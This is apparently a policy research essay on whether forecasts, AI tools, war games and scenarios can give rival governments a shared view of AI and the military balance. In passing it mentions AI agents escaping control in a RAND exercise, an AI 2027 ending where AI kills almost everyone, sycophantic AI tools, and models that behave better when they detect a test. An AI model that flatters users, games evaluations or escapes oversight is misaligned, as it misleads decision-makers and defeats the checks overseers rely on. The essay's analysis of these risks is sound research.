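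The report has chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but none on which country is ahead or whether AI could let one country disarm another. Bengio and colleagues do say that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Leaders who had all read this would at least know that the others had heard of the third possibility.

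The United Nations has its own panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, no more than two from any country, who serve three-year terms as individuals. They write an annual report and thematic briefs, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. But the resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so it can't study whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence.

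In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave the "broad consensus" of its members, who did not have to endorse every point. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian. The panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and it warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable authoritarian rule. It also says most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

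The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, went further in a separate message, writing that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination," according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

Parts of the July report soon needed updating. It cited evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, which implies three- to eightfold growth a year. By November, METR's estimate implied tenfold annual growth. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

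### Do leaders use these reports?

The UN panel presented its report's findings in Geneva in July 2026, where representatives of all 193 member states met to discuss AI. The United States took part but had already objected to the panel. The Inquirer reported that one American official said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

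There is some evidence that the safety report has influenced laws. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an AI policy discussion held that July. Participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and harm to wider social systems) appear in Chinese AI law, and that California had drawn on the report for its rules on reporting AI incidents. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, which makes the claim about China harder to assess.

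These examples concern safety rules. They suggest that a report can give officials in rival countries the same vocabulary, which would help if they later had to negotiate. They don't show that any leader has changed their view of a rival.

The reports' lack of recommendations may also make their influence harder to detect. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN co-chairs left recommendations out to avoid politicising the evidence. By contrast, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018, published many recommendations in 2021, and Congress later wrote a number of them into law. The commission dealt directly with competition between the United States and China, but it advised only the United States.

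### Official estimates and defence studies

Intelligence agencies can combine public evidence with intercepted messages and reports from spies, and they are free to study military power. A National Intelligence Estimate of the AI balance would normally be secret, so the public would see only brief judgements. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, American agencies said China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement describes China's goal but gives readers little information about how close China is to reaching it.

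The American order of June 2026 on early access to AI models also gives security agencies a larger role. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier, and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the access scheme. The government's main technical standards institute is only consulted, and the order doesn't mention testing the models. A separate memorandum proposes a reserve of experts from private companies who would work on AI for national security. This could help because few people both understand AI and hold security clearances.

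The Pentagon is also studying future AI. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 required it to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The committee must examine AI more advanced than today's, including rivals' progress towards it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

| Channel | Who writes | Who must agree | How often | Does it cover power between states? |
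|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 30 independent experts | The writing team | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Very little |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Broad consensus of the members | Yearly, plus briefs | Shares of computing power, but nothing military |
| National Intelligence Estimates | American intelligence agencies | The agencies, which can record dissent | When officials need one | Yes, usually in secret |
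| AI Futures Steering Committee | Senior Pentagon officials | The committee | Report due January 2027 | Yes, for the American government |

None of these bodies gives American and Chinese leaders the same analysis of the military balance. A secret estimate could correct an American president's mistake, but China's leaders wouldn't know that it had. If the president published the estimate, they might take it for propaganda.

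Universities and think tanks can study military questions and publish the answers. Pruet and colleagues mention workshops at Stanford and work at RAND and Georgetown University, but say no coherent programme brings such research together on the scale required. OpenAI has started a conference series to help build one. Joint research by American and Chinese scientists might carry more weight in Beijing than anything an American company organised.

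### Which questions most need research?

Pruet and colleagues list 12 technical uncertainties and group them by how AI might change international security:

- **Military force:** When and how will AI speed up military science? How much easier will it make cyber, chemical and biological attacks? What would let it outdo people at strategy and negotiation?
- **National resources:** Will computing power decide how strong a country is? How much computing power and research will it take to reach the most important capabilities, and how fast will costs change?
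- **Understanding rivals:** Can AI work out secrets from public information? Will leaders have less time to decide? How well will AI predict and influence behaviour?

Much of the public argument about AI is over when more capable systems will arrive. Pruet and colleagues think this matters less than it once did, because people now mostly disagree about whether it will take about two years or about ten, and security institutions usually need even longer to adapt. The consequences of AI that already exists deserve more study.

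How AI affects science is among the most urgent questions, because so many others depend on the answer. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could slow science down if accurate predictions let researchers keep using wrong theories for longer. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues call for large, careful studies of how AI affects the pace of research. These studies wouldn't need secret information, and governments could repeat them with their own scientists.

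Secrecy is less well understood. A government can hide what its cabinet said about a war plan, but it can't stop others from discovering a scientific fact it has kept secret. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret, but outside researchers invented it independently years later. AI might make such rediscoveries much faster. A government could then lose a military secret without any spying or leak, and not realize it.

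### An example: could AI expose missile submarines?

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines that can retaliate because an enemy can't find them. In a scenario from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment, the field would be decades beyond what planners expected by the end of the class's service life.

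Whether this would let a rival disarm the United States depends on several smaller questions, including how far away a sensor could detect a submarine. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and researchers have long worked on using AI to separate this faint signal from background noise and combine it with other kinds of signal. Some extremely sensitive magnetic detectors use superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but have to be kept very cold. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make it more practical to spread detectors across the ocean. Pruet and colleagues write that AI is showing promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

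A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so even without background noise, a detector 1,000 times as sensitive could find the same submarine only 10 times as far away. Even an enormous advance in detectors might leave submarines hidden in most of the ocean.

The attacker would also need enough detectors. A detector with a range of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres all at once would take more than 3,000 of them. The attacker would have to keep them powered and connected, and prevent the other side from disabling them. Fewer detectors could search the area if they moved, but they would lose track of submarines between passes.

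Then the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. Suppose eight are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding all eight is only 43%. To be 99% sure of finding them all, the attacker would need a chance of nearly 99.9% for each. But if the chances are linked, because the same noise or trick hides either all the submarines or none, the chance of finding all eight could be close to 90%.

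Outside researchers could publish an upper limit on detection range without knowing the design of any particular submarine. Navies would have to check the other steps against secret facts about how quiet their submarines are, where they patrol and what decoys they can use. A useful result might be that submarines remain safe unless detectors can find them beyond a certain range. Each government could check this for itself, and it would remain true as AI improved. Analysts could also use it to judge which discoveries should worry them.

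### AI tools for strategic awareness

A study like this could take human researchers months, but a leader in a crisis may need an answer the same day. In *Design sketches* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes three kinds of AI tool that could help.

*Ambient superforecasting* would let an official ask about the future as easily as searching the web. If the official asked, "Is China about to overtake us in AI?", the tool would first turn this into precise questions, such as whether a Chinese model will score highest on a particular test within a year. For each question, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and estimate a probability. It would then summarise the answers, explain how the precise questions differ from the original one, and warn the official if it had a poor record on that subject.

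*Scenario planning on tap* is a proposed tool for exploring what might follow from a decision. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, and the tool would fill in the details and identify the main actors. AI models would play those actors, and another model, the game master, would decide what happened after each move. The tool would repeat this hundreds of times, then report the most common outcomes and the moments when a small change made a large difference. Forethought warns that any bias in the game master would affect everything that follows. If the game master always had rivals back down, repeating the simulation would not correct the error.

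*Automated OSINT* would help users understand the present. OSINT, short for open-source intelligence, is the analysis of public information such as company accounts, satellite pictures and official statements. When a user clicked on a news story, the tool would compare it with a database about the people and organisations involved, then suggest what might explain their behaviour. If a rival bought an unusual number of chips, for example, the tool might offer commercial, scientific and military explanations, with the evidence for each. Friedman similarly advises analysts to compare several explanations.

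Forethought thinks basic versions of all three tools are already possible, and expects governments, companies and other organisations to be their main users. Someone in each organisation would have to risk their own reputation to get a tool adopted. Forethought also expects the tools to improve common knowledge, because people who all have access to similar analysis are harder to mislead. Rival governments would get this benefit only if each knew that the other used such analysis and took it seriously.

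Automated OSINT is especially weak against rivals, because a government that knew others were using it could choose what to reveal. Khrushchev used boasts to make American analysts overestimate his missile force. A modern government could publish false purchase orders and research papers for a rival's AI to find.

### How well can AI forecast?

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly tests AI systems, which it calls bots, against professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

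| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to show that either team was better. Individual professionals still had an edge, and four of the ten beat every bot. But bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

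Bots have also done well in other contests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test.

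The best AI forecasting systems combine models from several companies. The models research different parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. Human forecasters can't practise like this because they can't forget what happened.

Governments are starting to use AI forecasting systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, though it doesn't describe the work. Hedge funds have usually been the quickest to buy these systems.

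### Questions without a track record

Most questions in these contests have clear answers within months. The spring contest, for instance, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Leaders more often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. According to a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think top human forecasters are still better.

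Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a president asks how likely war is if American forces go on alert. Governments often raise alerts when they already see signs of war, so war may be more likely after an alert than at other times, even if alerts help prevent it. The president needs to know how the alert itself would change the risk. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from the circumstances that prompted it. Unlike in a real crisis, they can return to a saved position, change one decision and compare the results.

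AI progress is especially hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems that year, and it then did. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which may work badly when progress is speeding up. Some experts think the misses are one mistake about the pace of AI, repeated across many questions, and that forecasters may do better in future. Telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't fix the problem, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out the consequences.

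Rival governments that consult similar AI systems might receive forecasts that agree but are all wrong in the same direction. Agreement would reduce the risk of war from mutual optimism, but both governments could be unprepared for a takeoff that came sooner than forecast.

### Tools that flatter, and tools that one side owns

AI models often give users the answers they want to hear. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes how AI can reinforce people's beliefs, accurate or not, and links this to several severe mental health incidents. A president who thinks a rival is bluffing might get a polished argument for that view and take it as independent confirmation. KGB officers in London sent Moscow the signs of war it had asked for, and an AI tool could do much the same even with no threat of punishment. A leader who disliked the tool's answer could also keep rephrasing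 the question until it produced a more welcome one.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes public tests that compare how well AI systems avoid flattery, bias and manipulation. In one simple test, a user who thinks the rival is weak and a user who thinks it is strong would ask the same question. If each gets the answer they hoped for, neither should rely on the tool. Testers could also ask the tool separately how likely each side is to win a war. If the two probabilities add up to well over 100%, the tool has the same bias that Friedman found in officials. These tests are less convincing if a model can detect them and behaves better than usual when it does.

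Forethought thinks these tools will probably do good if many people have them, but acknowledges that they could also help the rich get richer. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the wealthiest governments will have the best forecasts and could use them to outmanoeuvre others. Private data would widen the gap, and Mantic already gives its system data that the leading AI companies' models can't easily get.

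Countries that rely on foreign tools could also lose them. After the American government held back one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, many countries in an American-led technology partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep access to such models, according to participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues. China would have even less reason to depend on an American company's advice in a crisis. In some of Fey and Ramsay's examples, informing only one side leads to war.

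An open-weight model would be easier to share. Each government could run the same model on its own computers with the same public data, and would then know roughly what the other government was being told. But neither would know what secret information the other had added, or whether the other's leader believed the results.

Trust would have to come mainly from a good record on similar questions, and few such records exist. Forethought suggests testing AI models trained only on material from before a certain date. For example, researchers could train a model on documents from before September 1961 and ask it how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. They would have to make sure that no later history had slipped into the training data. If the model gave a range that included the true number, four, governments would have some reason to trust its method for judging hidden weapons programmes.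 They could not test the method on an AI takeoff in the same way, because there is no such precedent.

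## Do war games and scenarios change what leaders believe?

One expert told OpenAI that governments already have information about AI but lack a visceral belief in what it may do. People who run war games hope to supply that belief. A player who has had to decide how to respond to a rival's breakthrough may understand the problem better than someone who has only read about it. Players often say that a game affected them, and in one famous case a letter written at the time confirms it. But no published study appears to have measured senior officials' beliefs before and after an AI exercise, and there is little evidence that such exercises make beliefs more accurate.

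### Why play instead of read?

In a war game, players act as governments, companies or armed forces in an imagined situation, and umpires decide what follows from their choices. A tabletop exercise is a shorter and simpler version.

A president can read in a report that a country losing an AI race might attack, but a player on the losing side of a war game has to decide whether to do it. Opposing players also make moves that a planner would have missed. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran games for the American government, pointed out that people can't list the things that would never occur to them.

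PolicyEd, an educational website, explains that policymakers facing rare decisions find games compelling as evidence because of the experience of playing them. This also makes games useful to people promoting a cause, and some organisations have changed a game's rules or leaked its results to support their position.

Players may remember what they learn from war games. Rosen and Kerr (2024) cite research by Adam Wunische in which students learned from both lectures and simulations, but only the simulation students retained the knowledge. In that research, though, the teachers already knew the material, and nobody yet knows how an AI takeoff would go.

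Leaders also have to find time for war games. Most senior civilians in national security rarely or never take part in strategic simulations, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American think tank.

### How an AI strategy game works

Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented games about AI. Cotton-Barratt helped run the first, unstructured version in 2017, seven years before proposing that policy aim for common knowledge of the strategic situation. The game's organisers at Cambridge want it to help decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" (CSER, *Intelligence Rising*).

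Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the rules. There are four teams: two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games have 8 to 12 players. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, military power and cyber power. A turn represents two years and goes roughly like this:

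1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to pursue. A chart shows which new technologies each advance would make possible.
3. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
4. A facilitator decides what happens, using the teams' scores, personal judgement and dice. If China tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, more cyber power improves its chances but doesn't guarantee success.
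5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm from new AI products. Unsolved problems and hostile acts lower a score for global stability.

If teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification.

The game usually ends when a team deploys AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The team then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. If several teams deploy such systems, each rolls, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

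### What the organisers learned from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leading side from deploying its AI. Teams often stole research in secret, and the victims found out too late to recover. Rivals who waited until the last turns to negotiate usually failed to agree. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. The best outcomes came when players saw the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strong verification.

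In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team delayed, although many players knew the field and had argued for safety earlier in the game.

Some of these results follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments would be expected to react too slowly, as they usually did. The facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper about it. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

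The choice of players also matters. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They came mainly from Europe and North America, and some had to play China. They portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which is evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government, not of how it would behave. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

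The refusals to delay are hard to interpret. Players who gamble with humanity's survival risk only losing a game, and the rules reward deploying first. Real leaders would have far more to lose, but they might also trust their rivals less than the players trust each other.

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would take fast progress seriously. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts. The players therefore had good reason to be unsettled about speed, but the game would probably have unsettled them just as much if real progress had been slow.

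Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the game can greatly change players' beliefs, but they base this on impressions during and just after play. They have planned a separate study using surveys and interviews. After years of running the game, they themselves were more worried that an AI race would lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning such a race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They formed these views partly by watching people play a game whose rules they had written.

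### AI exercises for officials

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises that are easier to fit into an official's day. Each takes two hours and requires no preparation. Girven, who works on them, reports that the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in one year, aiming to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Players act as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and have spread around the world.

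Players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they thought it was an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

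Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom took part in the last of the four runs. Smith and colleagues recorded what players discussed and which capabilities they wanted, but did not report measuring whether anyone's beliefs changed.

RAND's later exercises involved more people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus and causes a pandemic.

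Senior officials have also played cabinet ministers in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials in each session (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The scenario drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the exercises were also a way to bring that report's findings to people who might never read it. In the scenario, criminals launch cyberattacks using a fictional AI model that the players' government has funded. Then a rival developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses the influence it had over the first developer.

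The officials spent part of the exercise debating whether they were in a crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Both problems exist outside the exercise, and a government can fix them whether or not the scenario is realistic. Finding gaps like these is probably the most dependable use of such exercises, since a missing plan or phone number is easier to check afterwards than a player's new view of a rival.

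In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a day-long exercise with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing immediately for the most difficult scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

### Vietnam: right, and ignored

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of games called SIGMA about the growing conflict in Vietnam. One of them ran from 6 to 9 April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players each, according to the record for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964*. Another followed in September.

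In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) find that the Vietnam war games kept producing the same result even when the players and rules changed. The American team bombed North Vietnam, the bombing failed to make it give in, and the war dragged on. According to the Hoover Institution, the games also predicted the need for as many as 500,000 American troops and the public anger at home.

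The games did affect some players. In 1964 the under-secretary of state, George Ball, wrote to the secretary of state to ask why officials were still considering air attacks after a recent game had shown that such attacks were ineffective. John McCone, the CIA director, recorded that the games had reduced his confidence in bombing. These documents are much better evidence than memories recorded decades later. But Ball had opposed deeper involvement in Vietnam since 1961, so the game may have given him an argument more than it changed his mind.

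Other players rejected the results. Air Force chief General Curtis LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and defence secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless or biased. Critics thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotion. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson.

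Johnson might have escalated even if he had seen them. At a Hoover panel in 2024, the historian Mark Moyar argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be far worse. He could not have learned from a game about bombing whether other Asian countries would also fall to communism.

The SIGMA games are famous partly because their forecasts were right. Kempster (1985) described the 1964 game to newspaper readers 21 years later in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, but few people write articles about old games whose forecasts were wrong. Schneider warned the panel's audience against judging a game by whether it predicted events. In 1964, McNamara had no way to know that this game deserved more trust than others, though the repeated results should have given him some reason to trust it.

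### Did Proud Prophet change nuclear planning?

Unlike the SIGMA games, Proud Prophet, a secret American game played in the summer of 1983, included the people in charge. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes how the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, so other players wouldn't know they were involved. Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days. Schelling led the umpires.

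The game began with a biological attack on the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded, and when NATO's defences began to break, Weinberger ordered the limited use of small nuclear weapons. The Soviet team responded with nuclear weapons of its own, and each side escalated further. Both explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other, and the game ended with half a billion simulated deaths.

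The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* credits the game with helping turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The evidence comes mainly from two people who worked on it. Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, described it in a 2022 interview. Paul Bracken, who chronicled it, writes that Weinberger and Vessey gave up several ideas afterwards, including using nuclear weapons early in a war and launching them on warning of an attack. They may well be right, but both had reasons to think the game mattered. The Pentagon has released its report on the game, but with the findings blacked out.

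NATO's official strategy, which allowed it to use nuclear weapons first, stayed in force until 1991. Any change must therefore have been in secret war plans or in how American leaders intended to use them.

Even if the game did change Weinberger's mind, it was weak evidence about the Soviet Union, because Americans played the Soviet side using their own understanding of Soviet war plans. Weinberger supposedly learned that Soviet leaders would not accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. The game could show him that his plan depended on Soviet cooperation, but only real Soviet officials could have told him whether they would cooperate.

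### AI 2027 and the power of a good story

Far more people can read a scenario than can take part in an exercise. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how an AI takeoff might happen. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates its research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down in time to make its AI safe.

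The following month Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance wondered what would happen if China didn't pause too. The interview doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind.

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events happening can't be more likely than one of them happening. If a scenario has ten steps and each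 is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

The AI Futures Project did not claim that events would follow its scenario exactly, and its staff thought AI might well take longer. About 25 tabletop exercises helped shape the scenario, so if a later exercise based on it ends the same way, that is not independent confirmation.

The forecasts have held up fairly well so far. The project scored its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario implied. In the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without it in early 2026, and three times as fast by January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as it had earlier. That falls between the scenario's two figures, although they compare progress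 with and without AI help, not with the company's earlier pace.

These checks cover the technical part of the scenario. Its most important claims for leaders, about how the American and Chinese governments would react to each other, mostly concern 2027 and later. Those claims could be wrong even if the scenario is right about how fast AI improves.

### Has anyone measured the change?

*A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) was an early attempt to answer this question. It surveyed the officials, officers and academics who had played in nine political and military games run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 82 of the 148 players replied. About 70% said they had learned something. The games had mostly made them more aware of things they already knew, and what they learned depended on what they already knew and believed.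 The same may have been true of SIGMA, which strengthened Ball's belief that bombing would fail and made LeMay more certain that the game was wrong.

Barringer and Whaley also asked about 14 imaginary crises taken from the earlier games. People who had played a particular crisis gave much the same answers about it as people who had played other games. The researchers were pleased, because critics had feared that playing would narrow people's thinking. But they also found no sign that playing a crisis changed what people expected to happen in it. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and nobody had asked the players for their views before they played.

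In a stronger study, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 college students either to play Defcon, a computer game that simulates nuclear war, or to read an article. They measured attitudes to nuclear weapons before and after, and found significant differences between the groups on three pairs of questions. So a game can affect attitudes differently from a text, at least among students and in the short term.

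The closest measurement for AI comes from a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Afterwards, half of them put the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% or more. The event raised their estimates, especially among newcomers to the subject, and made respondents more confident. The study had no comparison group, and nobody can yet say whether the new estimates were better than the old ones.

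Researchers could test AI exercises with a design similar to Friedman's calibration training, which used randomly chosen officials. Half of a group would play while the other half spent the same two hours reading a briefing with the same facts. Both halves would give probabilities before the session, just after it and six months later for events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a Chinese company will release the highest-scoring model on a particular test. If the players ended up more certain but less accurate than the readers, the exercise would have made a misjudgement more likely.

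## How can rival governments come to know the same thing?

To know the same thing, rival governments need evidence that both can check, or statements that would seriously harm the speaker if they were false. A briefing or a war game can correct what one government believes, but its rival may never hear of the correction or may dismiss it as a trick. The United States and the Soviet Union had evidence both could check by the 1970s, because each could photograph the other's missile silos from space. Nobody yet has an equally good way to check claims about AI. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not said what counts as an incident.

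Suppose North thinks there is a 50% chance that South has a secret weapon. South denies it, but it would do so whether or not it had one, so North should stay at 50%. North then sends inspectors who would have an 80% chance of finding the weapon if it existed. If they find nothing, North should lower its estimate to about 17%. South also has to know that North's estimate has fallen, or it will keep preparing for a frightened North. A joint inspection helps with both problems, because officials from both countries see the same thing and see each other seeing it. By contrast, the American disclosures about Ukraine in 2022 reached every government, but few could check them.

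### Bohr's plea to tell Stalin

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the scientists at Los Alamos, tried to persuade the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb before they had finished it. He was sure that Soviet scientists could build a bomb too. He thought that if Stalin discovered the project only when the weapon was ready, Stalin would assume that his allies meant to use it against him, and an arms race would follow. Bohr wanted to tell him that the project existed, without explaining how to build a bomb, and to propose international control while the three countries were still fighting the same enemy.

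Bohr met Churchill in May, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August. But in September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also ordered inquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

At Potsdam on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the bomb project from Soviet spies, but he showed little interest, and the Americans and British thought he hadn't understood. Both leaders knew about the bomb, but Truman didn't know that Stalin knew. Stalin also knew that his allies had hidden it from him for years.

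The secrecy therefore protected less than Roosevelt and Churchill believed, and it lost them a chance to reassure Stalin. An early announcement might have impressed him because he could see that his allies thought they were giving something away. It is much less likely to have prevented the arms race. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments knew by then that the bomb existed, but neither was willing to go first because it didn't trust the other to follow.

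### Missile defence, from Pugwash to the ABM Treaty

In the 1960s American scientists tried to convince Soviet scientists that defences against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against an attack by all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's missiles, the defence can stop the remaining 100. The other side may therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike, and build more missiles to overwhelm it.

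American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat helped to found. At a meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence, but most of the Soviet scientists were not persuaded.

Three years later Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara recalled that Kosygin grew red in the face and replied that defence was moral and offence was immoral. The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow. That September McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system of its own, officially to defend against China.

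The Soviet position had changed by November 1969, when talks on limiting nuclear weapons opened in Helsinki. The Soviet delegation said that even a country attacked first could still deliver a crushing reply, so starting a nuclear war would amount to suicide. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

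The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a network of experts made it possible for the American and Soviet governments to come to the same understanding of arms control. American strategists and scientists worked out the theory in the late 1950s, and several of them took jobs in Kennedy's government. They passed the theory on at Pugwash and similar meetings to Soviet colleagues, some of whom had influence with Soviet leaders.

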